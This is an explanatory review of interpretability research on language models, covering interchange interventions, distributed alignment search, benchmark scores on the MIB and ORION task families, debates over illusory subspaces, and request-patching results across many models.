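Unlike the first kind of source, the second can distinguish the hypotheses, but a patch with no effect would also leave the answer at D. MIB's main scores average over all three kinds, so such a patch would score about 33% on the position hypothesis and 0% on the letter hypothesis.

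In Gemma-2 2B, the best method isolated the answer's position at the correct letter's token in the middle layers and at the prompt's last token in later layers. This order fits the causal model, in which the network finds the position before it looks up the letter.

### Choosing the features

A state vector usually contains several variables, so replacing the whole vector replaces all of them at once. Researchers therefore often use an invertible function to express the vector in other coordinates, replace only some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. MIB compares five ways of choosing what to replace.

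The simplest is to replace the full vector, which requires no training.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace. With the base and source states $h_b$ and $h_s$, the patched state is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_b + QQ^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The formula copies the source's value along these directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged. For example, let $h_b = (1, 3)$ and $h_s = (5, 1)$, and let $Q$ contain the single direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patched state is $(2, 4)$. Its two numbers add up to 6, as in the source, but their difference is still −2, as in the base. If the network represented a variable as the sum of two neurons, this patch would change the variable without replacing either neuron's whole value.

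DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent to make the patched network give the output the causal model predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. Mueller and colleagues used 16 directions for the carry and for the answer's position. For the answer's letter, they used half as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions.

The third method learns a mask over neurons, which in MIB means single coordinates of a hidden vector. Each neuron gets a weight between 0 and 1, and training with the causal model's predictions pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The final mask replaces some neurons and leaves the rest unchanged.

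The other two methods apply the same kind of mask to different coordinates. One uses principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the states vary most, and the other uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. Both methods use the causal model only to select coordinates, not to construct them. Autoencoders reconstruct the state imperfectly, so the second method adds back the base state's reconstruction error. As a result, any part of a variable that the autoencoder missed keeps its base value.

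### Scores for the carry

Mueller and colleagues tested each method at the last token of the second number and at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average IIA over all layers, in per cent, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask over principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
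| Mask over autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

These scores are weaker than they look. With random sources, the causal model predicts an unchanged answer about half the time. A patch with no effect would therefore score about 50% on the half of the pairs with random sources and 0% on the other half, or about 25% overall. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as at chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1.

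They suggest that the models differ because of tokenisation, since Llama-3.1 has single tokens for multi-digit numbers while Gemma-2 tokenises each digit separately. The failure may mean that the networks don't compute a carry, or that they represent it in a way none of the methods can isolate. It could also be because the tests covered only two token positions.

### Scores for multiple choice

The methods did much better on multiple choice. The next table uses the same format.

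| Method | Letter, Gemma-2 | Letter, Llama-3.1 | Letter, Qwen-2.5 | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Position, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 94 (100) | 86 (95) | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) |
| Mask over neurons | 84 (99) | 86 (100) | 46 (94) | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) |
| Mask over principal components | 57 (96) | 65 (99) | 22 (76) | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) |
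| Mask over autoencoder features | 73 (90) | 80 (99) | – | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – |
| Full vector | 61 (100) | 77 (100) | 35 (99) | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) |

The full vector's scores of 99% to 100% for the letter are expected, because copying the whole final state at the last token must also copy the source's answer. The position scores are more informative. In Llama-3.1, DAS reached 91% at its best layer, compared with 68% for the full vector, which suggests that DAS separated the position from other information in the same state.

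Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons, scoring lower on average over layers in all six comparisons in the two tables. This contradicted some expectations, because researchers train sparse autoencoders to obtain more interpretable units than neurons. The comparisons cover two public collections of autoencoders, GemmaScope and LlamaScope, and a few variables chosen in advance. The multiple-choice dataset is also small, with about 100 questions for training and 50 in the public test set.

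### Predicting the size of an effect

A causal model can also predict a number instead of an answer. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues modelled the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues had found that these heads carry two signals about that name, its position in the first clause and its identity. The causal model predicts the logit difference between the right and the wrong name:

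$$\text{logit difference} = 0.048 + 2.005\,p + 0.768\,t$$

The position signal $p$ and the identity signal $t$ are each 1 normally and −1 when an intervention reverses them. The prediction is 2.82 with both signals intact, 1.29 with the identity reversed, −1.19 with the position reversed and −2.73 with both reversed.

If each variable has to correspond to whole heads, the position fits best with heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 (mean squared error 2.45), and the identity with head 8.10 (2.82). DAS lowered these errors to 2.20 and 2.08 by using subspaces of the heads' outputs. The two signals therefore appear to be at least partly separate, but a mean squared error of 2.20 still corresponds to about 1.5 logits, which is large compared with the differences the model is meant to predict.

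### The BlackboxNLP 2025 entries

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition based on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the track for causal variables, with two extensions of DAS. During training, the first extension passed the features through a small neural network with non-linear functions. The second, called orthogonal, used a single non-linear function, tanh, without the extra network.

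On multiple choice, the first extension raised the average score for the answer's position from 77% to 81% in Llama-3.1 and from 78% to 81% in Qwen-2.5. The gains were larger on RAVEL, a set of questions about the country, continent and language of cities. A method has to change one of these attributes without changing the others. In Llama-3.1, the orthogonal version raised the average for the country from 58% to 70%. It did not help with the carry, scoring 53% compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

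Arad and colleagues caution that better scores may not mean better explanations, because a flexible method could learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They call for more controls to rule this out.

### Dormant pathways

The same concern applies to ordinary DAS, because its training rewards any direction that produces the predicted output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, shows how a direction can produce that output without containing a variable that the network uses.

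Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to transfer the number, but it leaves the third unit unchanged. It uses the variation in the first unit to make the second nonzero, which no ordinary input does.

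MLP blocks provide many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, a block has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find the position of the names in indirect object identification, at the last token in layer 8. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, aiming to make the model prefer the wrong name.

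| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A reduction of 100% would remove the model's average preference for the right name. The direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of it that cannot influence the output, which they interpret as evidence of a dormant pathway. Removing the corresponding part of the direction in the residual stream reduced its effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. They consider the residual-stream direction a faithful representation of the names' position, and they argue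 that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

### The reply to the dormant-pathway argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test can also reject good explanations. In the copying network, both sides agree that the third unit carries the number. Wu and colleagues split its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, into a part that cannot influence the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch with the remainder alone, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would classify the third unit as an illusion too.

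The calculation depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a patch along the subspace that the remainder spans, which means rescaling the remainder to length 1. The patched state is then $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the arithmetic does not support this. However, the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. The example therefore does not show that the test can distinguish good directions from bad ones.

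In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2, where the direction in the MLP block switched at most 4.2% of answers, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They see this as a failure to find any structure, not as a misleading success, and cite scores of about 85% in their own work on Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the logit difference by half can matter even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

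The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as real features of how the network represents information. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their result could also be described as two subspaces in the component that both represent the variable and normally cancel each other out. They consider this implausible because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

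### Comparing a part with the whole

The MLP direction in GPT-2 had a much larger effect than all the hidden activations together, 46.7% compared with −8%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole. For small changes, the effect of replacing a state is approximately

$$w^\top \Delta = w^\top QQ^\top \Delta + w^\top (I - QQ^\top)\Delta$$

Here $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ is the difference between the source and base states, and $w$ measures how sensitive the logit difference is to each coordinate. The first term on the right is the effect of the learned subspace, and the second is the effect of the rest of the state. The first can exceed the total only if the second is negative. For the MLP block in GPT-2, this would mean that the rest of its activations push the answer about 55 percentage points the other way.

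A large effect therefore does not show that a method has isolated a variable well. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to the training objective of DAS. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so it favours directions that leave out whatever counteracts that answer. On a task about film reviews, a learned direction in the final state of Qwen2.5-0.5B had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When they changed only the objective, using a squared error whose target was the effect of replacing the entire input, the excess nearly disappeared across 14 models.

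Inside the network, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at most tested locations, including some where the whole-state patch had no significant effect. Patching the whole state involves no training, so it serves as a baseline for DAS. IIA can hide the difference between them because it records only whether the answer changed, not by how much.

When the causal model predicts an output that differs from the source's answer, a higher IIA for DAS than for replacing the whole state is not in itself a sign of inflation. In MIB's multiple-choice task, for example, patching the answer's position should produce B when the source's answer is R. Replacing the whole state can fail here because it also moves the letter.

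### Alignments that fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general objection. DAS can only rotate or reflect the coordinates of a state, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. They prove that researchers can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task if this function is unrestricted and a few other assumptions hold.

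This follows from two of the assumptions, that each layer's state still determines which input the network received and that each possible output is produced by some state. A sufficiently flexible function can then recover the inputs from the states, work out the algorithm's answer and choose a state that leads to it. The match would reflect what the function can compute and would not show that the network itself uses the algorithm.

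Sutter and colleagues tested this with indirect object identification on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their causal model had one variable, which recorded whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible non-linear function, they reached 100% IIA on models with random, untrained weights. They could also align the causal model with the two smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

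More flexible alignments can also remove the evidence that a computation is located in particular layers. In a three-layer network that compares pairs of inputs, linear alignments worked well in the early layers and much worse in the third, while non-linear alignments worked almost perfectly in all three.

The practical results were less absolute than the theorem. For one algorithm, which copies the first input, even non-linear alignments stayed at about 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to functions that were still not flexible enough. When they used different names for training and testing in indirect object identification, the non-linear alignment failed on the new names. A test with unseen content can therefore expose some alignments that have only memorised their training data. MIB includes such a test for the same task, with names and objects in its private test set that are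 absent from the public data.

Another control is to restrict alignments to linear functions. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear alignments came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. This would be expected if the alignments depended on something the model had learned. However, their IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear alignments can also learn part of the task.

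The restriction is justified only if networks represent the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. This supports linear alignments as a working assumption, but the evidence is limited because a method that searches only for linear representations would miss non-linear ones. MIB did not find a carry, for example, but one could still be represented non-linearly.

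## What must a synthetic task family provide?

An interchange intervention is informative only if the competing hypotheses predict different outputs. In MIB's addition task, some pairs of prompts could not distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the answer, because both hypotheses predicted the same output. Avoiding this requires control over what differs between the base and source prompts, which is the main reason researchers write their own prompts.

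### Making rival hypotheses disagree

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied how models look up an item in a list. In a base prompt, the model might be told that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asked what Tim loves. The model could find the answer using the position of Tim's clause, his name, or a pointer to the word "tea".

A source with the same list and a question about Ann would not help, because all three hypotheses predict "ale" after the patch. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore also rearranged the list. In their source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Each hypothesis about the patched state now predicts a different word:

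| What the patched state contains | Predicted answer in the base |
|---|---|
| The position of the clause (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing that later layers use | tea |

The result is still ambiguous because "pie" is also the source's ordinary answer, so the model may have chosen its next word before the patch. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge this and address it in a separate experiment. Their definition of the pointer suggests how to tell a pointer from an answer the model has already chosen, because only the pointer needs its target to occur in the base prompt.

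The length of the list also matters. Position explained the models' answers well in some earlier studies that used only two or three clauses, but it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers in the middle of a 20-clause list.

### ORION: a table and a query

For their study of retrieval, Variengien and Winsor built ORION, a collection of 15 datasets in six domains. They argue that earlier studies often described their datasets only briefly and controlled individual tokens case by case. Every ORION dataset must instead meet the same explicit requirements.

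Each prompt comes with an abstract description, which consists of a context $C$ and a request $R$. The context is a table. For a story about a veterinarian called Christopher in Valencia, it looks like this:

| Name | Role |
|---|---|
| Valencia | City |
| Christopher | Main character |
| veterinarian | Character's job |

The request is a query in the style of SQL, a language for searching databases. The question "What is the city of the story?" becomes:

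`SELECT Name FROM Context WHERE Role = City`

The correct answer, written $R(C)$, is the result of applying the request to the context, here "Valencia". The same notation covers all six domains:

| Domain (number of datasets) | Context | Request | Example answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (3) | A short story | A question about the city or the main character's name or job | Christopher |
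| Translation (3) | An English article that names several people | A partial translation that stops just before a name | Miller |
| Factual recall (2) | A famous person or a country | A question about that person or country | America |
| Variable binding (3) | A maths problem with quantities of objects | The start of a solution that needs one of the quantities | 20 |
| Induction (1) | A list of paired random strings | The first string of one pair | T, the start of the second string |
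| Type hints (3) | Python code that defines several variables | A function call that needs a variable of a certain type | D |

Variengien and Winsor also made a mixed set from the three question-answering datasets, which they do not count among the 15.

### Two stories and two questions

Let $C_1$ be a story about Alice in London and $C_2$ a story about Bob in Paris. Let $R_1$ ask for the city and $R_2$ for the character's name. The four combinations have four different answers:

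| | $C_1$: Alice in London | $C_2$: Bob in Paris |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$: city | London | Paris |
| $R_2$: name | Alice | Bob |

Suppose the source combines $C_1$ with $R_1$ and the base combines $C_2$ with $R_2$. Because the answers differ, a patch at the last position can show whether the state contained the source's answer (the model outputs "London") or only its request (the model outputs "Paris"). An output of "Alice" would mean the model had applied the base's request to the source's story.

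If we move Alice to Paris, the source's answer, $R_1(C_1)$, and the answer to its question about the base story, $R_1(C_2)$, are both "Paris". If the patched model gives this answer, the experiment cannot show whether the state contained the request or the finished answer. Using Bob's prompt as the source and Alice's as the base distinguishes these cases. A transferred answer then gives "Bob", a transferred request gives "Alice" and an ineffective patch gives "Paris".

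This problem can arise in ORION, because Variengien and Winsor drew each story's city from a list of only three to five. Two stories chosen at random should therefore share a city in 20% to 33% of cases. These matches are too rare to explain the near-perfect success rates that Variengien and Winsor report for the best layers of Pythia-2.8b, but the pairs in which they occur are uninformative.

Random pairs can also share a question. The questions cover three attributes, so this should happen about a third of the time. When it does, a patch with no effect still gives the expected answer. Variengien and Winsor account for this by normalising accuracy so that 0 corresponds to the accuracy of answering a random question about the base story.

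### The five requirements

Variengien and Winsor set five requirements for ORION:

1. **Structured.** Every prompt has a description as a context and a request. Without it, researchers would have to work out separately for each task what to exchange and which answer to expect.
2. **Decomposable.** Every request in a dataset applies to every context in it, so $R_1(C_2)$ and $R_2(C_1)$ always exist. Otherwise, a patch could combine a question with a context in which it has no answer, and there would be no prediction to test.
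3. **Single token.** The answer is one token, and different requests have different answers in the same context: $R_1 = R_2 \iff R_1(C_1) = R_2(C_1)$. If a character called Paris lived in Paris, the next token would not reveal which question the model had answered. With longer answers, researchers would have to generate and compare several tokens after each intervention.
4. **Monotasking.** Exactly one row of the table matches the request. If a story moved from Valencia to Madrid, the question about its city would have two defensible answers, and a change from one to the other would be hard to interpret.
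5. **Flexible.** The collection covers different domains and levels of difficulty. A result from a single task could reflect a peculiarity of that task, and a task that only large models can do would prevent comparisons across model sizes.

The third requirement applies to requests within one context, so it does not prevent two stories from having the same city. Variengien and Winsor wrote automatic tests for the second, third and fourth requirements.

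### Building the prompts

ChatGPT helped write the templates and the lists of values that fill their slots. A program then combined these values into tables and requests and turned them into text. Where a fixed template was too rigid, GPT-4 wrote the text.

The question-answering datasets share 100 stories of this kind. For each story, Variengien and Winsor chose the main character's name and occupation, the city, the season, the time of day and an action. They also chose the order of these details and a "master story" to imitate, then told GPT-4 to write a paragraph of fewer than 150 words that included every detail in the chosen order and stayed as close as possible to the master story. They wanted to leave GPT-4 little freedom, so that the chosen values would describe the story as fully as possible.

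Variengien and Winsor wrote the questions by hand, with three phrasings for each attribute. In the simplest dataset, the prompt ends with the start of a suitable answer, such as "The story takes place in". GPT-2 small, with 125 million parameters, answers all of these prompts correctly. But these final words depend on the question, so the last position contains some information about the request from the start. A second dataset ends every prompt with "The answer is" and a quotation mark, so any difference between questions at the last position must have arrived through attention. Only larger models can do this version. A third dataset puts the question before the story.

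### Why CounterFact did not fit

Meng and colleagues' CounterFact, a standard dataset for studying factual recall, violates the second requirement. Its prompts combine a subject, such as a person or a city, with a relation, such as a profession or the country a city belongs to, but many of these relations apply only to certain subjects. For example, if a patch transferred the question about a country's capital to a prompt about Muhammad Ali, no answer would count as correct.

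Variengien and Winsor replaced it with two datasets in which every question applies to every subject. One contains 94 countries and the other 243 notable people, with three questions about each. The questions about people cover gender, continent and nationality. To build the dataset of people, they started with 4,000 of the most popular people in a historical database and kept those for whom GPT-2 answered all three questions correctly. The resulting dataset is suitable for comparing models of different sizes, but it excludes any fact that GPT-2 gets wrong.

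CounterFact still works for experiments that change only the subject. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", each followed by the same list of possible answers. Both subjects fit the relation, so both prompts have a correct answer. However, the pair cannot show whether a patch from the Paris prompt transferred the city or the finished answer, because either would produce "France".

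### The source input partly defines the task

Mueller and colleagues argue that the source input defines the task to a large extent. They illustrate this with indirect object identification. In one of their base prompts, Nick and John visit a car dealership and "Nick offered a nail to", which the model should complete with "John". They provide eight sources for each base prompt. Five of them are:

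| Prompt | Names in the first clause | Name in the second clause | Correct answer | Change from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nick, John | Nick | John | – |
| First clause swapped | John, Nick | Nick | John | Position of the answer |
| Second clause swapped | Nick, John | John | Nick | Answer and its position |
| Both swapped | John, Nick | John | Nick | Answer, but not its position |
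| Random names | Max, Fred | Max | Fred | All names, but not the pattern |
| Three names | Nick, John | Bob | None | No name occurs twice |

The other three combine random names with each of the swaps.

To see why the choice matters, suppose a head raises the logits of both names in the first clause by 2, regardless of which is the subject. With the second clause swapped, the comparison is between "John" and "Nick". The head raises both equally in both runs, so patching it has no effect. With random names, the comparison is between "John" and "Fred". The head adds 2 to "John" in the base run but 2 to "Fred" after the patch, so its contribution to the logit difference falls from 2 to −2.

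The first experiment covers how the model selects between two people in the sentence. The second also covers how it identifies which people are in the sentence. The head matters only in the second experiment, although both use the same base prompt.

Mueller and colleagues find circuits using the source with three names, which removes the repetition that identifies the subject. They use the three swaps to find the variables for the repeated name's position and identity. Every base prompt has fixed sources, so researchers can compare methods on the same pairs. Arad and colleagues describe the same arrangement for the BlackboxNLP competition.

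The choice of replacement activations also affects the results of automatic methods. Mueller and colleagues used the same approximation to search for circuits in GPT-2 small in two ways, replacing activations either with those from the three-name source or with averages. They then tested both sets of circuits with three-name sources. On a measure of how far circuits of different sizes deviate from the full model, where 0 is best, the first set scored 0.03 and the second 0.29. They expected this difference because the first search used the same kind of replacement as the test.

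Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploration, because they narrow down which information a component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. Researchers can then replace all components outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Zhang and Nanda recommend changing the words of the prompt, and report tentative evidence that some other ways of corrupting the input make the model behave abnormally.

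Ordinary benchmark questions give researchers less choice of what to vary. MIB includes the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions such as how a tiger gets its stripes. Because the questions share no template, Mueller and colleagues could not replace one part of their content at a time, as they did in the synthetic multiple-choice task. They changed only the order and labels of the options. These changes can show how a model selects an option, but they cannot separate the pieces of scientific knowledge it uses.

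### Screening for tasks that a model can do

If a model mostly guesses, its activations may not contain the information that the experiment is meant to transfer. Variengien and Winsor therefore analysed a model on a task only if its accuracy was above 70%. They studied 106 of the 270 possible pairings of 18 models and 15 datasets. Models with more than 6 billion parameters exceeded this threshold on every task.

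The result of such screening depends on how researchers count correct answers. On indirect object identification, Llama-3.1 8B gave the right name as its most probable next token in 71% of MIB's public test prompts. When Mueller and colleagues compared only the two names in the sentence, its accuracy was 100%. The figures differ because the model often gave some other word a higher probability than either name.

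The model must also be able to answer the source prompts correctly. In the synthetic multiple-choice task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B both answered every original question correctly. When Mueller and colleagues labelled the options with random letters instead of A to D, accuracy fell to 52% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. If the model gets a source prompt wrong, patching from it is not a clear test, because the patched state may contain the wrong letter or position.

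### New names and varied templates

A method that learns from examples can learn details of particular names or wordings. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues used 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. They split the templates and words into separate sets for training, validation, public testing and private testing. They also checked that each name was a single token in all the models.

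One arithmetic task family has six templates for each operation, four in words and two with mathematical symbols. Varied templates make it less likely that a result depends on one phrasing, but researchers still have to compare results across templates to check.

### What the controls cost

The single-token requirement excludes most of what people use language models for, such as explanations and longer pieces of text. It can even exclude some models from a simple task like subtraction, which *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* includes only for Llama-3.1 8B because Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into digits. ORION is also limited to requests with one condition, so it can include a request for the city of a story, but not for the character who is both a veterinarian and in Valencia.

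Stories written by GPT-4 are more natural than the sentences about Mary and John, but they give researchers less control. One ORION story is about an architect in Cusco. Its table contains the word "architect", but the story also mentions a skyline, an unfinished building, steel and concrete. A story about a veterinarian would differ in many of these words too. When researchers patch between two such stories, they cannot attribute the effect to a single cell of the table as confidently as they could to a single changed name.

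Screening by accuracy also leads researchers to focus on successes. Variengien and Winsor's causal model always gives the correct answer, so it cannot predict a language model's mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested whether circuits reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes. It compared the full model with Wang and colleagues' circuit and three automatically discovered ones on indirect object identification, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

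Wang and colleagues' circuit left out some of the computations that cause these errors. Restoring 63 combinations of heads and positions raised the share of errors reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The new test set contained 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so an average over all prompts would barely change if a circuit failed to reproduce them.

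Using more prompts that the model gets wrong to find the circuit does not solve the problem by itself. On the harder ARC questions, Gemma-2 2B answered 38.4% of the prompts used to find the circuit incorrectly, yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Such gaps arise partly because models often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change the choice. When *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* compared correct and wrong answers that were similarly close, several of the gaps on ARC shrank, but a gap remained for every circuit tested on indirect object identification.

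## What did patching across fifteen retrieval tasks find?

Variengien and Winsor ran the same experiment on 18 models, testing each on every ORION task it could do reliably. They patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and averaged the results of 100 patches between randomly chosen prompts for each layer, model and task. The models belong to four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2) and have between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. Two are instruction-tuned versions of Falcon, and the rest are base models, which are trained only to predict text.

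### Request-patching in Pythia-2.8b

The effect of a patch depended on the layer. The table uses the earlier example, in which the source asks for the city in Alice's story and the base asks for the name in Bob's. It shows the results for Pythia-2.8b on the dataset where every prompt ends in the same words:

| Layer of the patch | Answer in this example | Strength of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | "Bob", the base's own answer | 100% of normal probability |
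| 15 to 16 | "Paris", the answer to the source's question about the base's story | 100% of normal accuracy |
| After 27 | "London", the source's own answer | Over 80% of normal probability |

Variengien and Winsor call the middle result request-patching, because the patch transfers the request without the story.

Request-patching also worked between templates, for example when the question came before the story in the source and after it in the base. Variengien and Winsor conclude that the patched state represents the meaning of the question, not its wording. However, the questions cover only three attributes, so a state containing just a simple label such as "city" would produce the same result.

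### Results for all models and tasks

Variengien and Winsor compared the 106 pairings of models and tasks at the layer where request-patching was strongest in each. In 98 pairings, patching gave the answer to the source's question about the base's story at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. According to Variengien's forum post, 56 pairings exceeded 90%. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the same patches to choose the best layer and to measure the effect, but this could not account for effects this large.

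A 2023 version of Variengien and Winsor's study describes the patch as forcing the model to do the two steps separately. The layers that produced the patched state had no access to the base's story, and the layers that used it had no access to the words of the source's question. A model that could only interpret the question while reading the story should have done badly.

On the question-answering task in the table above, request-patching reached over 80% of normal probability at a range of layers within 40% to 80% of the models' depth. The base and instruction-tuned Falcon models had about the same range. Variengien and Winsor take this as a sign that fine-tuning changes little about how these models process the task.

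The factual recall tasks show that the retrieval step does not have to copy a word from the prompt. A middle-layer patch transferred the relation, such as "continent", but left the subject unchanged, so the model had to recall a different fact about the same person or country. Mor Geva and colleagues had similarly found that the relation reaches the last token before the model extracts the matching fact.

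### Induction and Llama 2 70B

The main exception was induction, the task with pairs of random strings. Request-patching was weaker on this task in large models. In most models, the layers where it worked best were also earlier than for other tasks, plausibly because the request is only a string to look up.

Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models may do both steps of induction in parallel. One layer could pass the string to the last token, and another could find the string's partner. Large models have many heads per layer, so several sets of heads could do this redundantly in overlapping layers. Some of the retrieval would then have already happened at any layer that contains the request. They did not test this explanation.

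In Llama 2 70B, request-patching worked best between layers 39 and 43 on every task, and at layer 42 on factual recall, induction and translation. The relevant layers were more spread out in Falcon 40B. Variengien and Winsor could not determine whether the size of Llama 2 70B or some detail of its architecture was responsible for the difference.

The best layer for a patch can vary between requests, and it is not necessarily where the model works out the request. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) replaced the last token's state in a request for a tool with the state from small talk. In a Gemma model, the effect peaked at layers 15 and 16 for two of the five requests and at layer 33 for the other three.

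### Scoring the two-step algorithm

Variengien and Winsor also expressed their account as a causal model that first represents the request and then applies it to the context. They defined three layers for each pairing:

- $L_1$ is the last layer at which a patch leaves the base's own answer with over 80% of its normal probability.
- $L_2$ is the layer where request-patching is strongest.
- $L_3$ is the first layer at which a patch gives the source's own answer over 80% of its normal probability.

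Let $M_L$ be the model's answer after a patch at layer $L$. The interchange intervention accuracy for a task is then

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{3}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[M_{L_1} = R_2(C_2)] + \mathbb{1}[M_{L_2} = R_1(C_2)] + \mathbb{1}[M_{L_3} = R_1(C_1)]\Big]$$

where $R_1$ and $C_1$ are the source's request and context, and $R_2$ and $C_2$ are the base's. The published definitions and formula have the answers for $L_1$ and $L_3$ the wrong way round, as the reported results make clear.

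After normalisation for random guessing and the model's usual accuracy, the score exceeded 85% in 91 of the 106 pairings. Exceeding 85% is not very demanding, because the choice of $L_1$ and $L_3$ almost guarantees high values for the first and third terms. If both were 100%, a middle term of 55% would give an average of 85%. Variengien and Winsor acknowledge that a stricter threshold for choosing $L_1$ and $L_3$ would raise the score but push both layers towards the ends of the network, where the predictions are trivial. The results for the middle patch alone are therefore better evidence.

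### Different components for different prompts

The same division did not appear at the level of individual heads and MLP blocks. Variengien and Winsor measured each component's direct effect on the answer in Pythia-2.8b, using the question-answering task, to which they added questions about the season and the time of day. For each prompt, they listed the components that accounted for more than 3% of the total effect, then compared the lists.

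| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Different prompts, any question | 18% |
| Different prompts, city | 23% |
| Different prompts, character's job | 28% |
| Different prompts, character's name | 33% |
| Different prompts, season | 43% |
| Different prompts, time of day | 56% |
| Same prompt, averages over 3 sources | 73% |
| Same prompt, averages over 20 sources | 83% |

The last two rows are controls that show how much the lists differ just because the researchers drew different source prompts. This noise cannot explain an overlap of 18%, and grouping the prompts by question explains only part of the difference.

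Some heads responded to a single city. When the question asked for the city and the answer was Valencia, head 20.3 attended to the city's name and contributed directly to the answer, but it had little direct effect for other cities. Variengien and Winsor found similar heads for other cities, such as Cusco. A list of heads with large average effects could be misleading, because many of them would do little on any given prompt. The case study covers only direct effects in one model, so components that prepare the answer for later components could overlap more.

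### Comparison with naturally written questions

A patch could produce the right answer by an unusual route. To check for this, Variengien and Winsor patched from prompts about the character's name into prompts about the season, then compared the patched runs with runs on ordinary prompts that combined the base's story with the written question about the name.

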